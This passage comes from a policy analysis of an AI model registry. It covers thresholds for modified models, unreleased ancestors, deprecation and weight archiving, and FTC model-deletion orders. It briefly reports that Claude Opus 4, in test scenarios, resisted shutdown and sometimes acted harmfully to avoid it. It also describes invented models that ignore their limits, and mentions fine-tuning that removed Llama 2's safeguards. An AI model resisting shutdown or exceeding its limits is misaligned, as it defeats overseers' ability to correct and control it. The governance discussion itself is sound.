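A registry could deal with chains of small changes by keeping a running total of the compute added since the last full entry. Each firm would report how much it had added and pass the total on with the model. The firm that pushed the total past the threshold would have to file a full entry, even if its own change was small. It might fairly object to documenting other firms' work, but it could describe only its own changes and link to the earlier entries. The total would still be wrong if one firm in the chain stayed anonymous or reported nothing.

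### The 20% rule for model families

McKernon and colleagues would let a developer put similar models in one family. They compare this with the US Food and Drug Administration's practice of accepting one registration for medicines that have the same active ingredient and differ only in dose. But model families can vary far more. OpenAI's GPT-3 began as eight models, the largest 1,400 times the size of the smallest, and by 2024 at least fifty models could be called GPT-3.

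McKernon and colleagues suggest requiring a full entry for a new version if it exceeds the most capable version in its family by 20% in size, total training compute or amount of training data. Once reliable tests of dangerous abilities existed, a version would also need a full entry if it did 20% better on one of them or passed a set score. For any other version, the developer would report only its name.

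The design has two inconsistent time limits. One requires a full entry for a version released more than three years after the first registration. The other requires a version released after more than two years to start a new family. The two-year limit would always apply first, so the three-year limit would have no effect.

Companies would have a reason to put everything they make into one family. To discourage this, McKernon and colleagues would require all members of a family to have the same security standards and degree of openness. If one version became powerful enough to need better protection, the company would have to protect all of them equally well. The rule would probably work, but it would also separate related models. If Heron's company published Heron's weights and kept its successor's secret, the two would belong to different families, with nothing to connect them.

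The larger problem is the comparison itself. McKernon and colleagues compare a new version with the "previously most capable model". For size, that would usually be the version released just before. Suppose Heron has 70 billion parameters and its company makes each new version 19% larger than the last:

| Version | Parameters | Full entry if compared with the previous version? | Full entry if compared with the last full entry? |
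|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 70 billion | Yes, as the first | Yes, as the first |
| Second | 83 billion | No, 19% larger | No, 19% larger |
| Third | 99 billion | No, 19% larger | Yes, 42% larger |
| Fourth | 118 billion | No, 19% larger | No, 19% larger |
| Fifth | 140 billion | No, 19% larger | Yes, 42% larger |

In the third column, the company doubles Heron's size in four steps without filing another full entry. After ten steps the model has about 399 billion parameters, 5.7 times as many as Heron. A company that released a version every ten weeks could take all ten steps before reaching the two-year limit. If officials instead compared each version with the last full entry, the company would have to file a full entry for every second version.

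The same change would help with fine-tuning, which adds to a model's compute without changing its size. Each fine-tune of 10^24 FLOP adds about 3% to Heron's total, so none would reach 20% when compared with the previous version, but the seventh would bring the combined increase over Heron's full entry above 20%.

### Leaving the decision to the developer

A law can also describe the required change in words instead of numbers. California's SB 53, for example, refers to a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. Similarly, under long-standing EU guidance on product rules, as the European Commission quotes it, a product may count as new after important changes meant to alter its original performance, purpose or type.

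A qualitative test can cover changes that use very little compute, but somebody has to apply it. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal bill (Ball, 2025), would mostly leave this to developers. Anyone who fine-tuned a model would count as the developer of the result, but only companies that had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research over the past 36 months would have to publish a safety framework. In it, a company would explain how it decides that a model has changed enough to need new tests, a review of its safeguards and updated documents. The Federal Trade Commission could write more precise criteria.

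Letting developers set their own threshold has the advantage that they know much more about a change than any official does. But a company that wanted fewer tests could set a high threshold, and two companies could treat the same change differently. Both would be problems for a registry, because officials need a missing entry to mean the same thing for every company.

Lawyers still find it unclear when a fine-tuner becomes a provider under the EU AI Act. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, calls this one of the Act's most significant grey areas. He suggests looking at how much the model's behaviour has changed, or whether somebody has adapted it for a high-risk use. A start-up could judge for itself, before it began work, whether the use was high-risk, but it would need an agreed way to measure behaviour to judge how much the model had changed.

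### Small changes with large effects

Compute is a reasonable guide to how much a developer has put into a model, but a much worse guide to whether a modification has made it dangerous. McKernon and colleagues note that further training usually takes far less compute than the original training but can affect a model's behaviour disproportionately. Fine-tuning turned GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into the conversational ChatGPT. In the BadLlama project, researchers easily removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 by fine-tuning its published weights.

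Such a change can fall far below the one-third line. The European Commission estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Fine-tuning Heron, which has 70 billion parameters, on 10 million tokens (about as much text as a hundred novels) would therefore take about 6 × 7 × 10^10 × 10^7, or 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP. Somebody could do this more than two million times before reaching the line of 10^25 FLOP. A change of that size would fall below even a one-hundredth threshold.

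The Commission argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change a model's risks, so the modifier should assess them. This suggests that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. On that view, Heron's company should have considered, before it published the weights, that somebody would strip out the safeguards. This is a sensible way to divide the work of assessing risk, but it gives officials no record of the modified model or who made it.

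Strictly, the Commission's test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third threshold is only an "indicative criterion" for such a change, so the Commission could perhaps argue that someone who removed Heron's safeguards had become a provider. But its FAQ presents the threshold as the test itself, and a developer who relied on the FAQ would have good reason to complain.

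Safety tests would be a better trigger in principle, because a version that refused far fewer dangerous requests than its parent would need a full entry, however little compute it had used. But few hobbyists could run such tests, and somebody who had removed the safeguards on purpose wouldn't report the result. It would be more practical to collect a short entry for every published fine-tune of a registered model and let officials demand a full entry for any they found worrying. The short entry would contain a name, a hash, the parent models, the compute added and a contact. Hosting sites already collect some of this, and officials wouldn't have to read an entry until it appeared in a search.

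### Ancestors that nobody released

Some models in a family tree are never released to the public, including some in the GPT-3 family. McKernon and colleagues wouldn't require developers to register unreleased models.

Suppose Heron's company trains a successor, Heron-2. In testing, the model repeatedly ignores limits on what it may do, so the company cancels the release but keeps the weights. It then trains them further to make two products, a chatbot called Heron-3 and a coding tool called Kite. Under the 2024 design, the company would register Heron-3 and Kite but not Heron-2.

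Officials would then have no record of what the two products have in common. If somebody found that Kite ignored its limits, officials would not know from the registry to check Heron-3. The company would have to submit its test results for the two products, but not the results that made it cancel Heron-2, which might be the most useful. If someone stole Heron-2's weights, officials would have no hash to recognise a copy by.

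Officials would learn more under the EU's rules, though not reliably. They might hear of Heron-2 early, because the duty to notify the European Commission can apply during training. But the Act's definition leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The Commission does count a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service for others, but it doesn't say whether training a successor counts as such work.

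The company would have to include the compute used to train Heron-2 in the totals for the two products, since both start from Heron-2's weights. The Commission would receive those totals, but the notification wouldn't have to name Heron-2. If Heron-2 had only supplied answers for training the products, the totals wouldn't include its training compute either.

A registry could close much of this gap by requiring a company that registers a model, such as Heron-3, to also register any unreleased model whose weights were used to make it. This could produce a great many entries, because companies save snapshots throughout training. It would probably be enough to cover unreleased models that the company had tested for release or had used to make more than one registered model, such as Heron-2, which meets both conditions.

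That entry would still arrive months after the company cancelled Heron-2. A stricter law could require one as soon as a company decides, for safety reasons, not to release a model. Companies might then record fewer such decisions, so it would be better to tie the duty to something easier to check, such as the start of formal release testing. Ball's draft handles theft differently. It counts unauthorised access to unreleased weights as a critical safety incident and would require large developers to publish their procedures for responding to such incidents.

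### Who should file the entry

Teichmann distinguishes four roles: the company that develops the original model, the fine-tuner, the integrator who builds the model into a product, and the deployer who uses that product at work. He argues that duties should follow control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. For a new version of a model, these criteria mostly point to the fine-tuner, who chose the training data and knows which model they started from.

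Who counts as the fine-tuner is less obvious when a customer adapts a model through the developer's interface. The customer supplies the examples, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. The European Commission would decide case by case, and treats control over the weights as an important factor. A registry should probably have the developer file the entry, because only the developer can compute the hash or delete the modified model.

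Hosting sites don't become providers under the guidelines when somebody else uploads a model. This seems fair, since a site with two million models can't vouch for all of them. But a site could refuse uploads that lack the short entry and automatically forward the entries it receives to the registry. The uploader would still be responsible for the entry's contents.

Integrators are normally responsible for their products but not for the models inside them. Under the guidelines, however, a company becomes a model's provider if it builds the model into a product for the EU market when the original developer has clearly ruled out use there. A registry could apply the same idea to Egret, whose maker is anonymous. The first identifiable business to offer a service based on Egret would have to register it or choose a different model.

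Together, these rules might look like this:

| Event | Entry | Who files it |
|---|---|---|
| Heron's company releases a version less than 20% above the last full entry, with no new dangerous ability | Short | Heron's company |
| The same company releases a version that passes either limit | Full | Heron's company |
| An outsider publishes a fine-tune or merge | Short, or full if the running total passes the line or officials ask | The outsider, through the hosting site |
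| A customer fine-tunes Heron through the interface and sells the result as a service | Short | Heron's company |
| A business builds a service on an anonymous fine-tune | Short, or full if officials ask | The business |
| A company tests a model for release, then shelves it | Short, with the test results | The company |
| A firm fine-tunes downloaded weights for its own use | None | Nobody |

The last row leaves a gap, since a criminal group could be such a firm. But a duty to register private fine-tunes would fall mostly on people who had done nothing dangerous, and officials would have no way to find those who ignored it.

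## Retiring a model and keeping its weights

Developers rarely retire a model in one step. They announce a date, recommend a newer model, and then end access to the old one in stages. They can do all of this without altering or deleting the weights, so a model that is no longer available in any product may still be stored in full on the company's disks. A registry would have to record how access ended and, separately, what happened to the weights.

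### How OpenAI and Google end access

Under its deprecation policy, OpenAI sorts the models in its API, the programming interface that other companies' software uses, into three states. An active model has no announced end date, while a deprecated model has one but still works. A model in shutdown "no longer accepts requests through the standard API". The company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants. It may give only two weeks for previews, and it can give less notice for any model for safety or compliance reasons.

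In practice the notice can be shorter than six months, even for well-known models. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove the remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from its API on 14 January 2027. OpenAI may be counting these dated versions as specialised variants.

ChatGPT users usually get less warning than developers do. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. When it removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT, it continued existing conversations on newer models.

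If a customer has fine-tuned one of OpenAI's models, the fine-tune stops working on the same day as its base model. OpenAI can enforce this because it holds both sets of weights. The makers of Egret and Bittern, the two fine-tunes of Heron's published weights, could keep running their models after Heron's company closed its own service.

Google handles some old model names differently. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), a guide for programmers, reports that from 1 December 2026 Google would redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models. A program that requests Gemini 2.5 Pro would then still get an answer, but from different weights. An investigator examining a harmful answer from January 2027 could easily test the wrong model unless a registry had recorded the date of the switch.

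The company that made a model may not control every service that offers it. Amazon and Google sell access to Anthropic's Claude models through their cloud businesses and, according to TecAdmin, set their own retirement schedules. Anthropic could therefore truthfully report that it had stopped serving a model that Amazon's customers were still using.

### GPT-5.5 after October 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and added it to the API a day later, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reported that the model was due to leave ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex on 14 October for people who sign in with a subscription. Developers could still use it through the API, so a programmer's access to GPT-5.5 in Codex could depend on how they signed in.

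OpenAI seems to have gone ahead with the removal. At the end of October, its *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* listed GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 models but not GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was still available through the API, and on 1 December TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reported that it had no shutdown date, except for a preview variant for cybersecurity work that was due to shut down on 1 February 2027.

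A registry with a single status field would have to call GPT-5.5 either "active" or "retired". An official who read "retired" might wrongly conclude that nobody could use it, while "active" would hide its removal from OpenAI's best-known product. The four-level identifier would avoid this by giving each deployment its own end date. The version would count as in use until its last deployment closed.

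OpenAI doesn't remove all models from its products in the same order. The Decoder, an AI news site, noted in May 2026 that OpenAI had already removed GPT-4.5 from the API, while paying ChatGPT users could still select it.

| Model | Announced date for leaving ChatGPT | Announced date for leaving the API |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 February 2026 | 14 January 2027, for the remaining versions |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 June 2026 | Already gone by May 2026 |
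| o3 | 26 August 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 October 2026 | None as of 1 December 2026 |

Some customers also keep a model longer than others. When OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, Enterprise customers kept it for six more days, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity.

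A retired model can also come back. OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4o in ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, and users protested. OpenAI evidently restored the model, since it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again the following February. A registry should therefore keep a dated list of changes for each deployment and allow a closed deployment to reopen.

Collecting shutdown dates needn't be much work. OpenAI already puts a model's shutdown date, if it has one, in a machine-readable field. A registry could check that field every day instead of waiting for the half-yearly updates in the 2024 design.

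### Anthropic's promise to keep weights

OpenAI's deprecation policy covers notice, replacements and access, but doesn't commit the company to keeping or deleting a model's weights. The dates Google publishes for its API are also about access. Anthropic went further in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025. It promised to preserve the weights of all models it has released to the public, and of every model it uses significantly in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists.

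The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised these steps as more than he had seen from any other AI lab. This is a well-informed reader's impression from 2025, not a survey of every company's policy.

Anthropic didn't define "significant" internal use. The invented model Heron-2, which failed its release tests and then became the starting point for two products, might not qualify. Training snapshots and versions without safeguards might not qualify either. This vagueness is tolerable in a voluntary promise, but a law would need to specify which versions it covers. Otherwise, companies could delete the ones most likely to embarrass them.

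Anthropic gave four reasons for wanting to soften the effects of retirement. One is that some users value a particular model, even when newer ones are more capable. Another is that researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones. The most speculative, according to Anthropic, is that models might have interests that retirement affects.

The remaining reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, particularly by a model that didn't share its values. It mostly used ethical means, but when the scenario left none, it sometimes took harmful actions to avoid the shutdown. Anthropic hopes that models will react less badly if retirement is less final. This is plausible, but the company offered no experimental evidence that promising to keep the weights changes how a model behaves.

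Before retiring a model, Anthropic also interviews it about its development and use and asks what it would prefer for future models. The company stores the transcripts with its own analysis but doesn't commit to acting on the answers. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the model's answers were broadly neutral about its retirement and included requests for a standard interview procedure and more help for users attached to a model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a trial version of a support page.

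Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chat service, and to developers on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that staff chose this model for continued access because many users and researchers were fond of it. In the retirement interview, the model's answers expressed an interest in sharing its reflections outside ordinary chats, so Anthropic set up a newsletter for its essays. Staff review each essay before posting it but don't edit it.

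The Decoder was more critical, saying in its headline that Anthropic couldn't stop humanising its models. Researchers can benefit from continued access whether or not that criticism is fair. Opus 3 is so far an exception, because Anthropic made no similar commitment for later models. It is also another hard case for a registry's status field, since Anthropic calls it retired but subscribers can still chat with it.

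### Reasons for keeping a model that nobody serves

The best argument for a legal duty to archive weights is probably that they can serve as evidence, though this isn't among Anthropic's four reasons. Suppose an accounting firm uses Heron as an agent. In March 2027 Heron sends a client's money to the wrong account, and the client sues in 2029, after Heron's retirement. The firm's logs record what Heron did. With the weights, an expert could also give Heron the same instructions 1,000 times and count how often it repeats the mistake. If it does so 300 times, the developer will struggle to argue that the payment was a rare error, but if it does so only once, the court may look harder at how the firm set Heron up.

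Existing document-retention rules would preserve a description of Heron but not the means to repeat the test. American companies generally have to preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, but that duty may come too late if the developer deleted Heron in 2028, before anyone had complained.

Retiring a model also makes experiments on it harder to repeat. If a psychologist publishes an experiment on GPT-4o in 2026, other researchers won't be able to repeat it through the standard API after 14 January 2027. Storing the weights makes a later repeat possible only if the company lets somebody run them. A registry law could require developers to consider research requests for archived models, much as Anthropic does with Opus 3. Mowshowitz also wants practical ways to keep some access to old models.

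Archiving a retired model's weights does little for users who are attached to it, because they also want to keep using it. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date*, the company said it would generally retire models two generations old to free computing power for newer ones. One user called GPT-5.6 the only model usable for cybersecurity research, and another threatened to cancel a subscription. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」終了予告にユーザー反発 「GPT-4o」に続き、旧モデルの存続求める声* quotes a user who compared the loss to losing a friend. It also reports a Reddit suggestion that OpenAI keep old models with usage limits or an extra charge. These comments show that some people care a great deal, but not how many do. When OpenAI was removing o3 and GPT-4.5, it described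 them as having limited usage.

The argument from models' own interests is much harder to assess. Anthropic says it is unsure whether its models have any moral status. If they do, deleting the weights could be a serious, irreversible wrong, while keeping them leaves the decision open. But a model with interests may not gain anything from files that nobody runs. For a registry, this argument is at most a supporting reason to keep weights, because the case for keeping them as evidence holds whether or not models have interests.

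### Two terabytes on a shelf

At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes. If storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, keeping three copies in different places costs $120 a month, or $1,440 a year. That is negligible for a company that can afford to train such a model.

Serving the model costs far more than storing it because the weights have to be in the memory of specialised chips whenever it runs. At 80 GB of memory per chip, the weights alone would fill 25 chips. The model also needs working memory, so the company would probably use 32 chips, in four servers of eight. At $2 per chip per hour, they would cost about $561,000 a year, roughly 390 times as much as the three stored copies. A popular model would need many of these groups of servers. Both prices are assumptions, but even large errors wouldn't close the gap.

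This gap explains why Anthropic could promise to keep every released model's weights, calling it a "low-cost first step", and still retire most of the models. The company says the cost and complexity of public access grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

A company could keep an old model in storage and load it only when somebody needs it. Commenters on the forum LessWrong discussed this under a copy of *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*. One expected occasional restarts to cost nearly as much as running the model full-time. Another replied that most of the expense comes from serving millions of users, so a monthly restart would need very little computing, unless reinstalling the software proved difficult. The figures above support the second view. Ten hours on 32 chips would cost $640, which is affordable for a court case or a research grant, so the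 software is a more serious worry than the cost of computing.

### What the archive needs besides weights

The weights are useless without several other things. A complete archive of Heron would include:

- **The inference code.** It relies on other software that changes over time, so an archive should contain the exact versions of both.
- **The tokenizer.** This program splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. If "bank" is number 4,012 in Heron's tokenizer and number 977 in its successor's, Heron would read the wrong words with the successor's tokenizer and produce nonsense.
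- **The configuration.** These settings include the number of layers, the format for marking each person's turn in a conversation, and how much randomness the model uses when it picks a word.
- **The safeguards.** Filters and hidden instructions can change an answer before the user sees it.
- **A suitable machine.** The code may run only on certain chips, which could be hard to find in fifteen years.

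An investigator may need only the model or the whole service, depending on the question. She would run Heron without the filters to find out what a thief could do with it, but she would need the whole service as it was on the day in question to find out why the accounting firm's client lost money. A full reconstruction of the Claude Fable 5 service would also require Claude Opus 4.8, because Fable 5's safeguards passed some questions to that older model. If the service could search the web, no archive could restore every page it might have found.

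The archive should also contain the files that the company used to serve customers. If Heron's company trained the model at 16 bits but served a 4-bit copy to save money, an expert who tested only the 16-bit version might miss a fault that appeared during compression. One product name can also cover several versions. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026 to change its style, so an archive labelled "GPT-5.5 Instant" would have to specify whether it came from before or after that date.

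Even a complete archive may not reproduce an old answer word for word. Different chips can add numbers in a different order, which affects the rounding and occasionally changes which word the model picks. This matters little when an expert runs the same test 1,000 times and looks at the pattern in the results.

Companies can find missing parts by restoring a model before they need it. While Heron is still in service, its company could store 1,000 test questions with Heron's answers. Every few years it would load the archived copy, ask the questions again and compare the results. Checking the hashes would reveal damaged files but not a missing tokenizer. A registry entry should therefore give the date of the last successful restoration, which is more informative than the word "archived". Anthropic promised to keep weights and reports but didn't list the other parts, most of which it would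 need to make past models available again.

### Theft and orders to delete

Somebody could steal any stored copy of the weights, and deletion removes this risk from the company's own systems. An archive should at least be offline and encrypted, so that a thief who takes the disk can't read the weights.

Encryption moves the problem to the key. If one employee holds it, that person can steal the model, or lose the key and make the archive worthless. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir described a way of dividing a key among several people. Suppose the company wants any three of five directors to be able to open the archive:

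1. Software treats the key as a number and chooses a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at that number.
2. It gives each director one other point on the parabola.
3. Any three directors can combine their points, since three points determine a parabola, and read off where it crosses the axis.

Two directors who combine their shares learn nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a parabola that passes through both their points. The company can also lose two of the five shares without losing the model. This scheme doesn't protect the weights while somebody is running them, so a restored model needs the same safeguards as one in service.

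A promise to keep weights can also conflict with an order from a court or regulator to delete them, for example because the developer had no right to its training data. Anthropic's commitment has no stated exception for this, but a voluntary promise can't override a court order. An archiving law would need an explicit exception for deletion orders, and it should let a court delay the deletion while the model is evidence in another case.

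### Who should hold the archive

Having the developer keep the weights is the cheapest and most convenient option, because it already has them, along with the software and people who know how to run them. But the developer also has the most to lose if an archived model becomes evidence against it, and it could go out of business.

In a bankruptcy, the person winding up Heron's company would have to raise money for its creditors. That could mean selling the weights to the highest bidder, whether or not that bidder had good security. If nobody wanted them, the storage bill might go unpaid until the cloud company erased the account. Anthropic's promise offers little protection against this, because the minimum period it guarantees ends when the company does.

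Even when the seller is healthy, a sale can put a promise to keep a model's weights at risk. If a buyer acquires all the shares in Heron's company, the company's promises formally continue, though the new owner could change a voluntary policy. The seller's promise doesn't bind a buyer who acquires only the weights. The law should therefore attach the duty to the weights, so that whoever buys Heron must also keep the archive and update the registry. The EU's passport registry lets a failing company transfer its entries to another company but can't make anybody accept them, so an archive would need a holder of last resort.

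Software companies already use escrow for a similar purpose. A small payroll software firm, for example, deposits its source code with a neutral agent, who releases it to customers if the firm goes bankrupt. An escrow agent could hold an encrypted copy of Heron and release it after an insolvency or a court order. The developer could pay in advance. Thirty years of plain storage at $1,440 a year would cost $43,200, though a secure building and guards would cost much more.

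The agent would have to check that the deposit was genuine, since an encrypted file of random numbers looks the same as an encrypted model. Before encryption, the agent could compare the files' hashes with the registry, load the model and run the test questions on it. This works best while Heron is still in service, because the agent can compare the deposited model's answers with those of the live product. The deposit should happen at release, both for this reason and because a company running out of money is unlikely to organise one.

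A national body, such as a library or a government testing institute, would probably outlast both the developer and the escrow agent. Many countries already require publishers to deposit copies of their books with a national library. But a single building holding every frontier model would be a major target for foreign spies, and some developers would fear their own government almost as much. Those fears would be easier to address if the national body held only encrypted files, and the developer, the escrow agent and a court each held a share of the key. If any two of the three shares could open an archive, neither the government nor a thief inside the agent's office could open it alone, and the agent and the court could still open it after the developer had closed.

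This arrangement would make sense for a few dozen frontier models, but the expense of checking each deposit would be hard to justify for the millions of smaller ones.

Published weights need much less of this. TecAdmin tells programmers tired of forced changes that an open model on their own server never gets retired. Many people will keep copies of a popular model without being asked, though an obscure fine-tune could vanish when its maker closes an account. If the registry holds the file's hash, a court can check whether a copy from a stranger's old hard disk has exactly the weights the developer published.

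## Ordering a model's deletion and proving it

Regulators may order a company to destroy a model it would like to keep, mainly when the company trained it on data it had no right to use. The American orders now have fairly settled wording, but they rely heavily on the company's own statement that it has deleted the model.

### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

In a 2019 case, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete the data it had collected from Facebook users. According to the law firm Locke Lord (2024), the order also covered any work product, including algorithms, that "originated, in whole or in part" from the data. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, because the company gives up what it gained from the data as well as the data.

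The 2021 case against Everalbum, which ran a photo app called Ever, has the clearest terms. The FTC alleged that the app switched on face recognition automatically for most users, who couldn't turn it off. It also alleged that the company promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy any "models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users.

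Two later orders are similar. The law firm Wiley describes one in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). The other, against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, is the FTC's *Decision and Order*, which a federal court approved in February 2024.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | Models to destroy | Deadline | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | Face recognition without consent; photos kept after users left | Any developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information | 90 days | Sworn statement |
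| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its app Kurbo | Collecting data from children under 13 without proper notice to parents or their consent | Any developed "in whole or in part" with the children's personal information | 90 days | Sworn statement |
| Rite Aid | Face recognition in shops without reasonable steps to prevent harm to customers | Any "derived in whole or in part" from the photos and videos | 45 days | Sworn statement, and any replies from outside recipients |

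None of these orders depends on how much of the training data was unlawful. If users' photos had made up 1% of Everalbum's training data, Everalbum would still have had to delete the model.

The orders also identify models only by the data used to develop them, not by name or hash. The company itself determines which models used that data, and the order gives officials no list to check the company's sworn statement against. A registry could supply that list if its entries named the training datasets, but the 2024 registry design deliberately leaves out the sources of training data.

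The Rite Aid order covers models made from customers' photos, so Rite Aid could have kept the face recognition system's files if a supplier had trained it on other people's photos. A separate five-year ban stopped the company from using face recognition in its shops.

Rite Aid had filed for bankruptcy two months before the FTC sued. According to the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), the bankruptcy didn't pause the case, because American bankruptcy law makes an exception for regulators enforcing the law. This exception is useful when regulators want a model deleted, since a failing company might otherwise sell the weights to pay its creditors.

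The proof was weaker in a 2026 case. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that in 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave the photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company, without telling its users. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its parent company on 30 March 2026, without imposing a fine or accusing Clarifai of wrongdoing.

According to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026), Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photo data. Nine days later it told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted any models trained on the data. As far as these reports show, it did not tell the FTC that it had deleted the models. Clarifai didn't say how long it had used them, and The Next Web notes that derived models may survive elsewhere.

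The FTC may order fewer model deletions from now on. In July 2023, one of its officials called the remedy a "significant part" of the agency's enforcement strategy, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). On the day of the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador described such deletions as "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule out any option, Law360 reports.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House also told the FTC to review old orders that burden AI innovation. *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (Krawiec, 2026) reports that in December the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose software could write customer reviews. The FTC still orders companies to delete data. Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026) describes one such order, from June, but does not mention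 deleting models.

### European data protection law

In the EU, national authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation. They can ban a company from processing personal data, order it to erase the data, and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together, issued an opinion on AI models in December 2024. It said that if a developer can't erase only the unlawful part of its training data, an authority may order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided that this is proportionate. A European developer could therefore argue that destroying a model over a few unlawful records would be disproportionate, an argument that the FTC's "in whole or in part" wording rules out.

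European authorities also worry about personal data inside the weights. A model can memorise somebody's address during training and repeat it years later. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of a course hosted on an EU website, advises companies to check a model thoroughly for personal data before archiving it or handing it to someone else, or else to guard the file as carefully as the data itself and eventually delete it.

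The chapter's other advice would suit a registry well. A company retiring a system should tell everyone who depends on it and write a report stating why and when it is retiring the system and who is responsible. It should also check whether any regulator has told it to keep the data. After erasing the data, including backups, it should record what it erased, when, and who authorised the erasure.

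This advice could conflict with a voluntary promise to archive every released model, such as Anthropic's. The regulation bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, so a developer would have to show that the archived weights contain no personal data or that it has a lawful reason to keep them.

### One order and four models

Suppose the maker of Bittern, the invented fine-tune of Heron, trained it on messages collected from children without their parents' consent. Someone else merged Bittern with Egret to make Stork, and another company trained Kestrel on Stork's answers. In March 2027 the FTC obtains an order against Bittern's maker with the same terms as its order against Rite Aid.

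| Model | What it got from the messages | "Derived in whole or in part" from them? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | Nothing | No | Stays in use |
| Bittern | Fine-tuning on them | Yes | Its maker destroys it within 45 days |
| Stork | A share of Bittern's weights | Probably | Its maker gets a letter, if Bittern's maker sent it the weights |
| Kestrel | Answers from Stork | Unclear | No letter, because its maker received nothing from Bittern's maker |

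The order binds Bittern's maker, its staff, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with the company. It is less strict for other recipients. Rite Aid had 60 days to identify the outsiders, other than government bodies, that had received the photos or any models made from them. It had to send them the order, tell them to delete the material and demand written confirmation. A recipient that ignored these instructions probably wouldn't be breaking the order, so the FTC would have to bring a new case against it.

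*The Law of Stop* (2026), a law article on interrupting AI agents, describes a similar division of control. The developer, the company that deploys an agent and the operator of the computers can each stop only part of the system.

If Bittern's maker had sent the weights to ten customers, it would know whom to contact, but if it had published them on Hugging Face, it might never have heard of Stork. With a complete lineage record, officials would find both Stork and Kestrel.

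Kestrel is the hardest case because it has none of Bittern's weights. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) proposes a rule for similar cases in copyright law. If a model is unlawful, courts would presume that any model trained on its outputs is tainted too, and so on for each later model in the chain. The later developer could rebut the presumption by showing that it had created its model independently, retrained it to cure the problem, or used a clean lineage. The rule would give developers a strong reason to keep records, but it would be harsh on a start-up that had bought answers without knowing which model generated them.

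Stork causes another problem, because someone could use it to rebuild Bittern. Suppose Stork is a weighted average of 60% Egret and 40% Bittern. If a weight is 2.0 in Egret and 2.4 in Stork, it must be (2.4 − 0.6 × 2.0) / 0.4, or 3.0, in Bittern. Anyone who has Egret and Stork and knows the proportions can repeat this calculation for every weight and recover Bittern, apart from small rounding errors. Deleting Bittern but keeping Stork would therefore achieve very little.

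The same is true of snapshots from Bittern's training and its quantised copies. The FTC's broad wording covers both, which closes the loophole the gun contractors used.

### Removing the data's influence instead of the model

Destroying a model also destroys everything lawful that went into it. Unlearning is an attempt to remove the influence of some training data while keeping the model.

Deleting the data after training doesn't achieve this. *Position* (2026), a paper on copyright in training data, points out that the data's influence is by then spread throughout the weights, so the company keeps the benefit of breaking the law. Breaking the law was the cheaper choice if a licence would have cost more than the likely penalty.

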